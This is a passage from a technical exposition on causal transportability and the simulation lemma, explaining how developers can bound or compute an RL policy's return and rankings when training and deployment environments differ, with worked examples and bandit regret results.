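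The amount of new data also depends on how finely the diagram divides the state. If cold weather makes a warehouse robot's battery drain faster but doesn't affect how it moves, the selection nodes belong only on the battery, and the developers need to measure only the battery's transitions. If a change affects only the color of the lights, and neither the policy nor anything else that affects the return responds to color, they need no new data.

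A marked observation requires records that pair the true state in deployment with what the agent receives, and a marked reward requires records of actions scored by the standard that applies there. An unrecorded state makes both cases harder because it can tie observations and rewards from many steps into one group, like the house and its repayment. A selection node on any member then affects the whole group, so the analyst can no longer replace one factor and keep the others.

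### The simulation lemma

Developers often know that the transitions differ a little but have no records from which to compute the new return. The diagram doesn't help here because a selection node doesn't show the size of a change. Developers can instead use the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning, which bounds how much a fixed policy's return can differ between two environments if their transition probabilities and rewards are close. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how agents should explore.

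The usual version discounts future rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, with γ below 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Write V(s) and V*(s) for the policy's discounted return from state s in training and deployment. Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest difference between next-state distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. Then

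|V*(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The second term comes from bounding the loss at each step. At most ε_T/2 of the probability goes to the wrong next states, and a wrong state can reduce the return by at most the whole remaining return, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). Summing this loss over all steps, with discounting, gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that transition errors are more serious than reward errors because their effect grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

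Lobel and Parr show that this argument overcounts. It misplaces a fresh ε_T/2 of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. They keep track of how much probability the two environments still have in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, and obtain

|V*(s) − V(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the rewards are the same and one per cent of the probability goes to different states at each step, ε_T is 0.02. The original lemma then limits the loss only to 99, which is almost no guarantee, while the new bound limits it to 49.75.

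No better bound is possible from the same information, because Lobel and Parr construct two environments whose returns differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it moves at each step with probability ε_T/2 to a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement must come from how developers fit the simulator, not from a better analysis of the gap.

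Lobel and Parr also give versions for runs of H steps without discounting. Return to the robot that slips with probability 0.02 per step in the simulator and 0.05 on the real floor, and suppose that it earns 1 for each step it begins upright and nothing after a slip. The two distributions differ by 0.03 for slipping and 0.03 for staying upright, so ε_T = 0.06. Over 50 steps:

| Quantity | Value |
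|---|---|
| Return in the simulator | 31.8 |
| Return on the real floor | 18.5 |
| Actual loss | 13.3 |
| Loss allowed by the original lemma, ε_T H(H − 1)/4 | 36.8 |
| Loss allowed by Lobel and Parr's bound | 23.9 |

The original lemma allows a loss larger than the whole simulator return. Even the better bound is well above the actual loss, because it must also hold for the worst case, a robot that never slips in the simulator. An analyst who knows the real slip rate can compute the exact value, 18.5, and doesn't need a bound.

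The lemma also gives the same bound whether or not the policy relies on what changed. In the two-cue example, the marker's reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.5, so the two distributions of the cues differ by 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. Applied to this single step, the lemma's reasoning bounds the change in any policy's return by half of that, 0.45. The marker-following policy loses exactly 0.45, while the sensor-following policy loses nothing.

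The two methods therefore work best together. The graph shows which variables the analyst can drop, and the lemma can then bound the effect of the remaining differences. The analyst still has to justify a value for ε_T that holds in every state the policy might reach. A model of the deployment environment fitted to another controller's records may be accurate only in the states that controller visited. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for this case, which adds a term for how far the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data.

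### What the algorithms take in and return

An analyst can find a transport formula by hand for small graphs. Larger graphs call for algorithms, which differ mainly in the data they allow. Bareinboim and Pearl's sID algorithm (2013) uses experimental data from one training environment and passive observations from one deployment environment. *General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) allows any number of environments and any mixture of passive and experimental data. It uses a single diagram in which each selection node has one setting per environment. Correa and Bareinboim's σ-TR algorithm can also evaluate policies and use data collected under policies.

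σ-TR takes in the selection diagrams, the outcome, the new policy and a list of the available distributions. It then works as follows:

1. Keep only the ancestors of the outcome in the graph with the new policy.
2. Split them into groups whose members are linked by hidden common causes.
3. For each group that contains no action, look for a source in which no member of the group is marked and none was set by an experiment or policy. Try to isolate the group's factor from that source's data.
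4. Fill in the action factors from the policy.
5. If every group has a factor, multiply them and sum out the variables that aren't in the query. Otherwise, report failure.

In the hospital example, the illness and survival each form a group, and step 3 finds the illness group at hospital 1 and the survival group at hospital 2. The running time grows at most in proportion to n⁴z, where n is the number of variables and z measures the number of available distributions. Unrolling a process increases n quickly. Fifty steps with four variables each give n = 200, which makes n⁴ equal to 1.6 billion.

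The algorithm searches for a formula using the list of distributions but not their numerical values, so developers can run it before collecting any data. If it fails, they can add a hypothetical deployment measurement to the list and check whether it then finds a formula.

An algorithm of this kind is sound if every formula it returns is correct, and complete if it returns a formula whenever one exists. If a complete algorithm fails, then no formula exists. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) explains that, in the closely related problem of identifying effects within one population, the algorithm either derives an expression or returns a part of the graph from which one can build two models that agree on the data but not on the answer. The two hidden-coin models are such a pair for transportability.

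The marker-following policy gives a simple example of such a pair. The two models differ only in the marker's reliability in deployment, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Both produce the same training data, and they also agree on the deployment data if those data record only how often the marker points left. But the policy's return is 0.5 in the first model and 0.9 in the second.

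"Not transportable" therefore means that the available data and assumptions don't determine the policy's return in deployment. The policy could still do well, since the marker might be as good in deployment as it was in training. More data or stronger assumptions can make the return computable.

### Data for every situation in the formula

A correct formula can't be used if the data don't cover the situations it refers to. For example, the conditional probability P(y | x) is undefined if x never occurs. The theory usually avoids this problem by assuming positivity, meaning that every combination of values of the observed variables has a probability above zero.

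Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, show what goes wrong without it. In their example, a hidden coin sets two variables, which one can think of as treatments, so everyone receives both or neither. Two outcomes share a second hidden cause. The do-calculus gives a formula for the effect of any combination of treatments, including one without the other, but nobody in the data ever received only one. Kivva and colleagues construct two models that agree on all the observed data. If someone gives only the second treatment, the two outcomes match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other. (The paper gives these figures as the probability that both outcomes are 0, which is actually half as large, but the argument is unaffected.)

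The missing assumption also affects completeness. An earlier 2019 paper by Lee, Correa and Bareinboim offered a proof that its algorithm is complete for a single environment. The proof constructs pairs of models in which some combinations of values never occur. Kivva and colleagues point out that positivity rules out these pairs, so the proof fails when positivity is required. They give a new algorithm for the single-environment problem and prove it complete under positivity, and *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) extends the result to conditional effects. The 2019 proof for several environments builds on the same construction. No verdict is known to be wrong because of this gap in the proof, and the formulas remain sound wherever positivity holds.

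Most calculations don't need full positivity. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2006 that, for identifying an effect in a single environment, it is enough if each value of the intervened variables has a positive probability given their observed direct causes. For an agent, this roughly means that the records include every relevant action in every relevant situation. The transport formula also requires the records to cover the situations that can occur in deployment. If the rover may start on ice and no training run did, the formula has no value for V(ice), and reweighting the other runs cannot supply one.

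A good policy can cause this gap in the data. Suppose the marker in the two-cue example had been right every time in training, and the developers have only test runs of the finished marker-following policy. The agent always chose the correct side, so those runs include no wrong choices. If a wrong choice loses 10 points in both environments, the return at a reliability of 0.5 is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. The reward mechanism is unmarked and the diagram permits this calculation, but the developers can't learn the 10-point loss from the test runs. They could probably find it in logs from early in training, when the agent was still exploring.

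In practice, a rare combination causes the same trouble as an impossible one. If the marker were right 99.9 per cent of the time in training, positivity would hold, but about nine in ten batches of 100 test runs would still contain no wrong choice.

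## How can one tell which mechanisms differ?

The algorithms that search for a transport formula don't check whether the selection diagram is correct. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that when no formula exists for the available data, stronger assumptions can still produce one. Deleting a selection node strengthens the assumptions, so a developer who wants a favorable result can get one by drawing fewer nodes.

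The absence of a single selection node can determine whether the available data are enough to compute an effect. In one of Park and Lee's examples, the analyst wants the effect of an action A on a reward Y, and the formula also involves two other variables, B and C. One source provides experiments that set both A and C, while another provides passive records. The analyst can take the distribution of C given A and B from the passive records because that source differs from the target only in A's mechanism. If C's mechanism differed there too, neither source could supply this distribution, since the experiments set C and so don't show how it responds to A and B.

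An analyst may leave out a selection node because of how the two environments were built, because a test on deployment data found no difference, or purely as an assumption. These reasons differ in strength, and the finished diagram does not show which one applies to each variable.

### Knowledge from building the environments

A simulator's developers know many of its simplifications, such as a single friction value for the whole floor or the absence of dust. These justify the selection nodes that the developers draw, but they may have simplified something else without noticing, so the known simplifications don't justify leaving other nodes out.

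To leave out a selection node because a mechanism is unchanged, developers need positive evidence that it is the same. Software provides the best cases. If the refund agent's test system and the live payment system run the same code, the developers can confirm this by comparing the files. But a mechanism also includes its noise distribution, which can differ even when the code is identical. Suppose the code contacts an outside bank that rejects one request in a thousand during testing and one in fifty on a busy day. The payment mechanism then needs a selection node unless the diagram has a separate variable for the bank.

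### Comparing logged steps

Deployment data allow a direct test if the logs from both environments record a variable and all its direct causes, and the variable shares no hidden cause with the others. An unmarked mechanism then implies

P*(v | direct causes) = P(v | direct causes)

For a transition, this means comparing the next states that follow the same state and action. The warehouse robot slips with probability 0.02 per step in the simulator and 0.05 on the real floor, so in 100 steps on the real floor it slips about five times. At the simulator's rate, five or more slips would occur in about 5% of 100-step runs, so this is weak evidence of a change. After 1,000 steps, the robot has slipped about 50 times instead of the expected 20, which leaves little doubt.

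A test like this can show that a node is necessary, but not that one is unnecessary. If it finds no difference, the mechanism may still have changed too little to detect, or only in situations the logs don't cover.

Tabulating transitions also becomes impossible when the state consists of camera images or dozens of joint angles, since no state ever occurs twice. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a solution in 2020, in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. ("Off-dynamics" means that the transition laws in training differ from those in deployment.) They train two classifiers, models that estimate which environment a logged step came from. One receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other only the state and the action. With equal numbers of steps from each environment, the ideal odds in favor of deployment are

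first classifier: P*(x, a) P*(x′ | x, a) / [P(x, a) P(x′ | x, a)]

second classifier: P*(x, a) / P(x, a)

Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves P*(x′ | x, a)/P(x′ | x, a), which is 1 everywhere if the transition is the same. A robot may visit different states in deployment only because it starts in different places. Without the division, the first classifier would also detect that difference, and an analyst might mistake it for a changed transition.

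Eysenbach and colleagues add the logarithm of this ratio to the reward while the agent trains in the simulator. For the slipping robot, the correction is ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.92 after a slip and ln(0.95/0.98) ≈ −0.03 otherwise, which averages to −0.012 over the simulator's steps. The average is never positive, and it is zero for an action with the same consequences in both environments. Training therefore favors actions that the simulator models accurately.

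The method assumes that every transition possible in deployment is also possible in the simulator. It also depends on what the logs record. If the logs omit box weights and the boxes are heavier in deployment, the classifiers may detect a change, but they can't distinguish heavier boxes from a more slippery floor. Later researchers developed many alternatives, but when Jiafei Lyu and colleagues compared methods for this problem in 2024, using a benchmark called ODRL, none did best across all kinds of shift.

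### What unlabelled data can reveal

Deployment logs often lack the true state and the reward. In the two-cue example, an analyst who never learns the prize's side, K, can't compare the marker with K, its direct cause, but can still count how often the marker and the sensor agree.

They agree if both are right or both are wrong. The sensor is right with probability 0.8, the marker with probability q, and their errors are independent given K, so

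P(agree) = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

In training, q is 0.95 and the cues agree 77 per cent of the time. In deployment they agree 50 per cent of the time, and solving for q gives

q = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5

The analyst has estimated the marker's reliability, and therefore the marker-following policy's return, without observing any prizes or rewards. The estimate is less precise than one from labelled data. With 1,000 pairs of cues, its standard error is about 0.026, compared with 0.016 if someone checked the prize's side in all 1,000 cases.

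The calculation depends on the absence of an arrow S → O. If the sensor has changed as well, this assumption fails, and the agreement rate no longer determines q. Write s for the sensor's reliability in deployment:

P(agree) = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

The agreement rate is 0.5 if the sensor still works and the marker is useless (s = 0.8, q = 0.5), but also if the sensor is useless and the marker is as accurate as before (s = 0.5, q = 0.95). In the second case, the marker-following policy still has a return of 0.95, and replacing it with the sensor-following policy would cut the return to 0.5.

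The errors must also remain independent. Suppose that in deployment, glare affects both cues, so that they tend to fail together. Both are right 50 per cent of the time, both are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and only the sensor is right the remaining 30 per cent. The sensor still has a reliability of 0.8, while the marker's is 0.5, no better than chance. But because the cues agree 70 per cent of the time, the formula would give the marker a reliability of 0.83.

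A third cue can help locate the change. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of those of the other two cues. It then agrees with a working sensor 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). This rate stays the same if only the marker has failed, but falls to 50 per cent if the sensor has failed. A few labels would also help. If someone checked where the prize was in 100 deployment cases, a working marker would be right about 95 times and a useless one about 50 times.

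### Finding an S-admissible set without a graph

In *Transportability without Graphs*, Konstantina Lelova, Gregory Cooper and Sofia Triantafillou search for a set of covariates that makes the transfer valid, rather than trying to locate the selection nodes. They point out that data can't identify a selection diagram of this kind. Their method requires an experiment from one environment and passive records from the other. Both datasets must include the treatment, the outcome and the same covariates, measured before the treatment. For an agent that makes a single decision, the experiment could be simulator runs with random actions, and the passive records could come from human operators at the deployment site.

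Their method looks for a set Z that meets two conditions. It must be S-admissible, so that the experimental result carries over. It must also be a backdoor set, which means that it blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X, so that the passive records give the effect of X as well. If both conditions hold, then

P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

An analyst can compare the left side, which comes from the experiment, with the right side, which comes from the deployment records. If they differ, at least one condition fails. If they match, both conditions hold, unless two errors cancel out, which Lelova and colleagues assume does not happen.

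For each candidate set, the method starts with a probability of 0.5 that the set is valid. It estimates P*(y | x, z) from the deployment records and calculates how well this estimate predicts the experimental outcomes, compared with a model that does not use the deployment records. It then updates the probability from this comparison using Bayes' rule. The search can be limited because, if any valid set exists, there is provably one within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest group of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. The algorithm builds a set from this group by adding or removing one variable at a time until no change improves the prediction. It returns an estimate of the effect only if the set's probability exceeds a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments.

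For discrete variables, Lelova and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 for a valid set and 0 for any other as both datasets grow. In simulations with 5,000 passive records and 50 to 300 experimental ones, the method identified the only valid set among four candidates with high accuracy.

A harder test used data from a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers. The researchers altered the outcome mechanism so that no set of covariates was valid. When the change affected 29 per cent of customers, the method rejected the full set of covariates in all 20 runs, even with 50 experimental records. When it affected 15 per cent, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 records and in 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test designed to find bias in small subgroups succeeded in all 20 runs with 1,000 records when its tolerance was strict. A developer whose agent fails only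 in unusual situations would probably have similar difficulty detecting the change.

The method can also return nothing even when the experiment would have been enough. A set may be S-admissible while a hidden cause distorts the passive records, and without the graph an analyst can't tell this apart from a changed mechanism. Developers can avoid this if an automated controller produced the deployment records and all its inputs were logged. Any set of earlier variables that includes those inputs is a backdoor set, so a mismatch then points to a difference between the environments.

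### Which variables have to be measured?

These methods work only if someone has recorded the right variables. Anders Huitfeldt and three co-authors argue in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* that selection diagrams require too many variables. An analyst who adjusts for pre-treatment covariates has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the two populations. Clinical researchers have traditionally tried to account only for variables that change the size of the treatment's effect, usually a much shorter list.

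Their example is a trial that finds no effect of homeopathy on cardiovascular disease. Suppose unmeasured causes of the disease differ between the trial's population and a second one. The selection diagram then has an open path from a selection node to the outcome, and the analyst can't predict the disease rate under treatment in the second population. But if homeopathy does nothing, that rate equals the rate without treatment, which passive data may already provide.

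Huitfeldt and colleagues propose transferring a different quantity. Among people who would avoid the outcome without treatment, they take the proportion who would still avoid it with treatment, and they define a similar proportion for people who would have the outcome without treatment. If both proportions are the same in the two populations, the analyst needs only the untreated outcome rate from the new one. For the side effects of codeine, a researcher would record earlier drug use and variants of a gene that affects how the body processes the drug, but could ignore other causes of the same symptoms. The approach covers only outcomes with two values, and the data generally determine the proportions only if the treatment doesn't cause the outcome in some people and prevent it in others.

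Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply with one of Huitfeldt's own examples. In an imaginary trial in Los Angeles, 17.5 per cent of people assigned to play Russian roulette die, compared with 1 per cent of the others. In New York, where nobody plays, 5 per cent die over the same period. A diagram with only the game, death and a selection node on death is not enough to determine what New York's death rate would be if everyone there had to play.

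Cinelli and Pearl add two variables. H is 1 if a person's health would kill them anyway, and B is 1 if the bullet is in the firing position. A person dies if either cause takes effect:

Y = H or (X and B)

The selection node now points at H, and H and B are independent. Health is still unmeasured, so the new graph is not enough on its own, but the "or" supplies what is missing. Of the 99 per cent in Los Angeles who would otherwise survive, the game kills a fraction

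(0.175 − 0.01)/0.99 = 1/6

This fraction also applies in New York, so the death rate there is 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6, or about 20.8 per cent. If the game instead multiplied the death rate by the same factor in both cities, the rate in New York would be 87.5 per cent.

Huitfeldt and colleagues are therefore right that a selection diagram alone can't yield this result, as Cinelli and Pearl accept. Cinelli and Pearl's reply shows that the missing knowledge can be added to the same kind of causal model as an assumption about the form of a function. Stating this assumption also makes clear when the transfer would fail. They note that New York's revolvers might have a different number of chambers, in which case B needs a selection node. With five chambers, the death rate would be 24 per cent. They also derive bounds for cases in which a treatment might save some people. With the numbers above, these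 are 16.8 and 20.8 per cent.

The general conditions are still under study. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) describes biological assumptions under which the ratio of survival rates is stable for treatments that raise a risk, and the ratio of risks is stable for treatments that lower it. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) relates stable effect measures to models of how a treatment works, and lists as an open problem how its theorems connect to selection diagrams.

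Developers often have knowledge of this form. Suppose a parcel counts as damaged if it arrived damaged or the robot dropped it. If the robot drops 2 per cent of parcels in both environments and 10 per cent arrive damaged at the new warehouse, the damage rate there will be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. The developers do not need to know why more parcels arrive damaged, but they do have to assume that damaged parcels are no easier to drop than intact ones.

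### One map for every query

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a single map can convert the whole training environment into the deployment environment. It assumes that the analyst already knows which mechanisms differ, so its theorems don't help to find them. The map comes from causal abstraction, a theory of how two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. In general, such maps may merge variables, for example by turning the speeds of a robot's four wheels into one speed for the robot, so they might help when a simulator and a warehouse have different variables. The paper uses a narrower version in which both environments have the same variables, graph and possible interventions. It therefore keeps the standard theory's requirement of shared variables, but relaxes the requirements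 that an exact formula exists and that deployment data are available.

A map here is a rule, possibly random, that turns values from training into values from deployment. A separate map for each intervention always exists, because a map can draw values from the deployment distribution regardless of its input. Felekis and colleagues therefore require the same map to work for every intervention. In the strictest version, the map must leave unmarked variables unchanged and convert each marked variable using only that variable's own value.

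They prove when such a map exists. If there are no hidden common causes, the analyst goes through the variables in causal order, and the map works if and only if each variable follows its deployment mechanism after the earlier ones are converted. For variables with finitely many values, this reduces to checking whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. A second theorem extends the result to groups of variables linked by hidden common causes, provided that no intervention splits a group containing a marked variable and that the arrows between groups form no loop. If the map exists, every causal query transports at once.

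In the two-cue example, a map exists as long as the experimenter fixes the agent's action. The map reverses the marker half the time, which lowers the marker's reliability from 0.95 to 0.5, and leaves everything else unchanged. When the marker-following policy chooses the action, no map of this strict kind exists. The action's mechanism is unmarked, so the map can't change the action, which still matches the old marker and disagrees with the converted one half the time. In deployment, the action always matches the marker. An analyst with deployment data on the marker can still compute the policy's return.

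When no exact map exists, Felekis and colleagues use the best approximate one to calculate an interval for each query. The analyst sets a limit on how much the marked mechanisms may change, and the interval holds for every deployment environment within that limit. The method needs no deployment data and can handle queries that have no transport formula. In tests on synthetic data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value when the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. Developers who have no deployment data must choose the limit based on what they know about the two environments.

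## Does a policy that was best in training stay best?

Developers choosing between two policies need to know which will have the higher return in deployment. Ranking the policies can be easier or harder than computing either return. In the two-cue example, the sensor-following policy has a return of 0.8 in deployment, and the marker-following policy has a return of q, the marker's reliability there. Following the marker is therefore better only if q exceeds 0.8. If the marker's reliability falls from 0.95 in training to 0.5 in deployment, the order of the two policies reverses.

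To rank the policies, the developers only need to find out whether the marker's reliability, q, is above or below 0.8. Suppose they check the prize's position in 20 deployment cases and the marker was right in 10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for q then runs from about 0.27 to 0.73. This interval is far too wide to predict the marker-following policy's return, but it lies entirely below 0.8. Estimating the return to within 0.03 would take about 1,000 checks.

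Knowing one policy's exact return in deployment isn't enough to rank it against another. The developers could know that the sensor-following policy earns 0.8 and still not know whether the marker-following policy earns 0.5 or 0.95.

We can also be certain which policy is better without being certain of either policy's return. Suppose the sensor may have changed as well, and its reliability in deployment is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the two cues agree 56 per cent of the time and their errors are still independent, the marker's reliability must be between 0.575 and 0.65. The sensor-following policy has the higher return in every such case.

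The intervals for two policies' returns can overlap even when one policy is better for every possible value of the unknown quantity. Suppose q lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The policy that goes left only when both cues point left earns (0.8 + q)/2, which is between 0.65 and 0.775, while the marker-following policy earns between 0.5 and 0.75. These intervals overlap, but both returns depend on the same q. The first policy earns (0.8 − q)/2 more than the marker-following policy, a difference of at least 0.025, so it is better throughout the range. An analyst who wants to rank policies should therefore bound the difference between their returns where possible.

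### Shifts that leave the best policy unchanged

Liao and colleagues show that only a changed reward mechanism can alter the best action in a fully observed one-step problem. This result requires the developers to choose among all possible policies, including those that pick a separate action for every situation.

A more limited set of policies can lose its best member even though no reward has changed. Suppose a rover can drive fast or slowly. Fast driving earns 10 on smooth ground and 0 on rough ground, while slow driving earns 6 and 4. A rover that can see the ground should drive fast on smooth ground and slowly on rough ground, whatever the mix. A rover that can't see it has to use one speed everywhere:

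| Share of smooth ground | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 80 per cent | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Deployment, 40 per cent | 4.0 | 4.8 |

A neural network too small to treat every situation separately faces a similar compromise, and training settles that compromise in favor of common situations.

For an agent that sees the whole state and acts many times, a marked initial state doesn't change which action is best in any state, since that depends only on what can happen afterwards. But a policy can be best in training and still choose badly in states that no training run reaches. If the new starting points lead to those states, two policies that tied in training may perform very differently in deployment.

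If the transition, observation or reward is marked, the policy that was best in training is not guaranteed to stay best. The developers then have to compare the policies' returns in deployment, and at least some of those returns may not transport.

### Bounds on returns that do not transport

When the data and the selection diagram don't determine a policy's return exactly, they may still limit it to an interval. Researchers call this partial transportability. Park and Lee (2025) apply it to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and no action affects later rounds.

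Their simplest test has two variables that the agent can set, A and B, and a reward Y that is either 0 or 1. B influences A, both influence Y, and A and Y share a hidden cause. The only selection node points at A. In the source environment, experiments have set B but not A. The goal is to determine what reward the agent would earn by setting both.

Setting A overrides its marked mechanism, so the answer is the same in both environments. The hidden cause prevents an exact answer, because the source data show only the values that A took by itself. When the experimenters set B to 0, A was 1 in 83.25 per cent of rounds, and the reward was 1 in all of these. Forcing A to be 1 would have changed nothing in those rounds. A was 0 in the other 16.75 per cent, and the data don't show what forcing it to be 1 would have done. The expected reward for A = 1 and B = 0 is therefore between 0.8325 and 1.

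The same reasoning gives limits for any action a and outcome y, which Charles Manski and James Robins published around 1990:

P(a, y) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a, y) + 1 − P(a)

The gap between the limits is 1 − P(a), so the limits are tight for values that the variable often took by itself and loose for rare ones. In the test they give the following intervals:

| Action | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
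| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.1675 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.8325 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.2965 | 0.7940 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.2935 | 0.7960 |

Setting A to 1 and B to 0 beats both actions with B = 1, because its lower limit is above their upper limits. The agent can discard those two actions before its first round, although it doesn't know the exact reward of any action in the table. The intervals don't show which of the two actions with B = 0 is better.

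The agent could also set B and leave A alone. A then follows its own mechanism, which is marked, so the source data provide no useful limits on the reward. Getting an interval requires a source in which the relevant mechanisms are unmarked, though hidden causes may still prevent an exact answer.

In larger graphs, Park and Lee split the expected reward by groups of variables linked by hidden causes, the same groups that the transport algorithms use. For a group that transports, they use the exact probability. For any other group, they use limits like those above, provided that some source has data on a larger group containing it and none of the smaller group's members is marked in that source. Multiplying and summing these limits can give a probability an upper limit above 1, which they replace with 1.

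### Bounds from actions the agent cannot take

Park and Lee also derive limits by comparing what different sets of actions could achieve. Suppose a drug affects heart health only by changing blood pressure, and blood pressure and heart health share no hidden cause. Doctors can prescribe the drug but can't set a patient's blood pressure directly. The expected result of any dose is an average of the expected results at the blood pressures it produces, so it can't exceed the expected result at the best possible blood pressure.

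This is a dominance bound. The best reward an agent can get is at most what it could earn if it could set more variables, and at least what it would earn from any action it can already take. Data about an action the agent can't take can therefore help to rank the ones it can.

A second test by Park and Lee applies the ceiling. The deployed agent can set B to 0 or 1, or do nothing, but it can't set A or C. Data from two sources together determine the reward for doing nothing, which is 0.4844. They limit the reward for B = 0 to between 0.2097 and 0.6783, and the reward for B = 1 to between 0.2752 and 0.8066. If the agent could also set A and C, its best choice would be to set both to 1. The reward for that transports exactly, at 0.7697, so the upper limit for B = 1 falls from 0.8066 to 0.7697.

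The agent still can't rank the three actions after this step, because the intervals for B = 0 and B = 1 overlap and both contain 0.4844. It has to try some of them to find the best one. Under the functions that Park and Lee chose for the test, the true rewards are about 0.40 for B = 0 and 0.60 for B = 1.

### Using the bounds while learning

An agent that can experiment in deployment wants to find the best action without wasting many rounds on worse ones. Researchers measure the waste as regret, the total expected reward lost compared with choosing the best action in every round. Park and Lee's algorithm works as follows:

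1. List the actions that could be best in at least one model with the given causal graph.
2. Compute an interval for each action from the source data, and tighten it with the dominance bounds.
3. Drop every action whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit of any available action.
4. In each round, give every remaining action a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries it more often. If the score is outside the action's interval, move it to the nearest limit. Choose the action with the highest score.

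Without the intervals, step 4 is a standard bandit method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". The bonus makes the agent try actions it knows little about. The interval prevents it from being optimistic about an action the source data have already shown to be poor.

The regret guarantee shows how much this can save. For rewards between 0 and 1, an inferior action whose upper limit reaches the best action's reward can add at most

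8 ln(T)/Δ + 4.3Δ

to the expected regret over T rounds, where Δ is the difference between its reward and the best one. If its upper limit is below the best reward, only the second term remains. With Δ = 0.2 and 50,000 rounds, the guaranteed maximum falls from about 434 to less than 1. An action dropped in step 3 adds nothing, because the agent never tries it.

Park and Lee compared their algorithm with a version that used the same causal graph but no source data. They generated the models' functions at random and repeated each test 1,000 times, with 50,000 rounds per run:

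| Test | Mean regret without source data | Mean regret with source data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130.2 | 47.9 | 37% |
| Second | 220.8 | 85.3 | 39% |
| Third | 173.6 | 95.7 | 55% |

The second test shows that intervals can help without eliminating any action. The reward for doing nothing is already known to be 0.4844, so the agent's score for that action stays fixed and there is little reason to spend rounds on it. But regret varied widely between runs with source data, and its standard deviation of 113 was larger than its mean.

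In the third test, the source data show that one action always earns a reward of 1. No action can do better, so an agent that repeated it would have no regret. The algorithm still tries other actions whose upper limits also reach 1, so its regret is 95.7. Its method of clipping scores doesn't use all the information in the transported data.

All these losses are small, since even a regret of 220.8 is less than half a per cent of the largest possible total reward over 50,000 rounds. The savings matter most when each trial is expensive or dangerous, as it is for a robot that may break. The figures are provisional, because Park and Lee published a revision in 2026 that corrected the algorithms and proofs and added or recomputed experiments.

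This line of work began in 2017, when Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim used data from another environment to clip the scores of a bandit algorithm in a few small graphs. *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments* (Bellot, Malek and Chiappa, 2023) extended the idea to arbitrary causal graphs. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) added a context that the agent observes before it acts. According to Park and Lee, the two later studies consider only actions that set a single variable. Park and Lee also contrast their own fixed intervals with approaches such as Bellot and colleagues', which keep updating the parameters of a causal model as new rewards arrive. Such an approach can learn about one action from the results of another, but the analyst must specify the whole model parametrically.

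### When the diagram behind the bounds is wrong

The regret guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true rewards, which depends on the selection diagram. As with transport formulas, the danger is leaving something out of the diagram. Park and Lee point out that an unnecessary selection node or hidden cause only makes the agent explore more than it needs to, while a missing one can produce an interval that excludes the true reward.

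A wrong interval does more damage here than a wrong starting estimate would. Suppose an agent in the two-cue example chooses each round whether to follow the marker or the sensor. The developers have left out the selection node on the marker, so they carry over 0.95 as the exact reward for following the marker and 0.8 for following the sensor. The algorithm drops the sensor in step 3, and the agent never tries it. If the marker's true reliability is 0.5, the agent loses 0.3 per round, or 300 over 1,000 rounds.

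An ordinary bandit algorithm would have exposed the mistake by trying both actions. The developers can guard against it by comparing the observed rewards with the intervals. An average of 0.5 after 100 rounds is incompatible with an expected reward of 0.95, so they should then restore the dropped action and redraw the diagram.

### Choosing among many policies

So far the agent has had only a few options, but training searches through a vast number of policies. An agent with two actions and ten yes-or-no inputs can face 1,024 different observations, which allows 2^1024 deterministic policies, too many to write a separate transport formula for each.

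Some of those formulas may not exist. The two-cue example has 16 deterministic policies, because the agent goes left or right for each of four pairs of cues. Four ignore the marker, and their returns transport from the training data: 0.8 for following the sensor, 0.2 for doing the opposite, and 0.5 for always going left or always right. The other twelve use the marker, so their returns don't transport.

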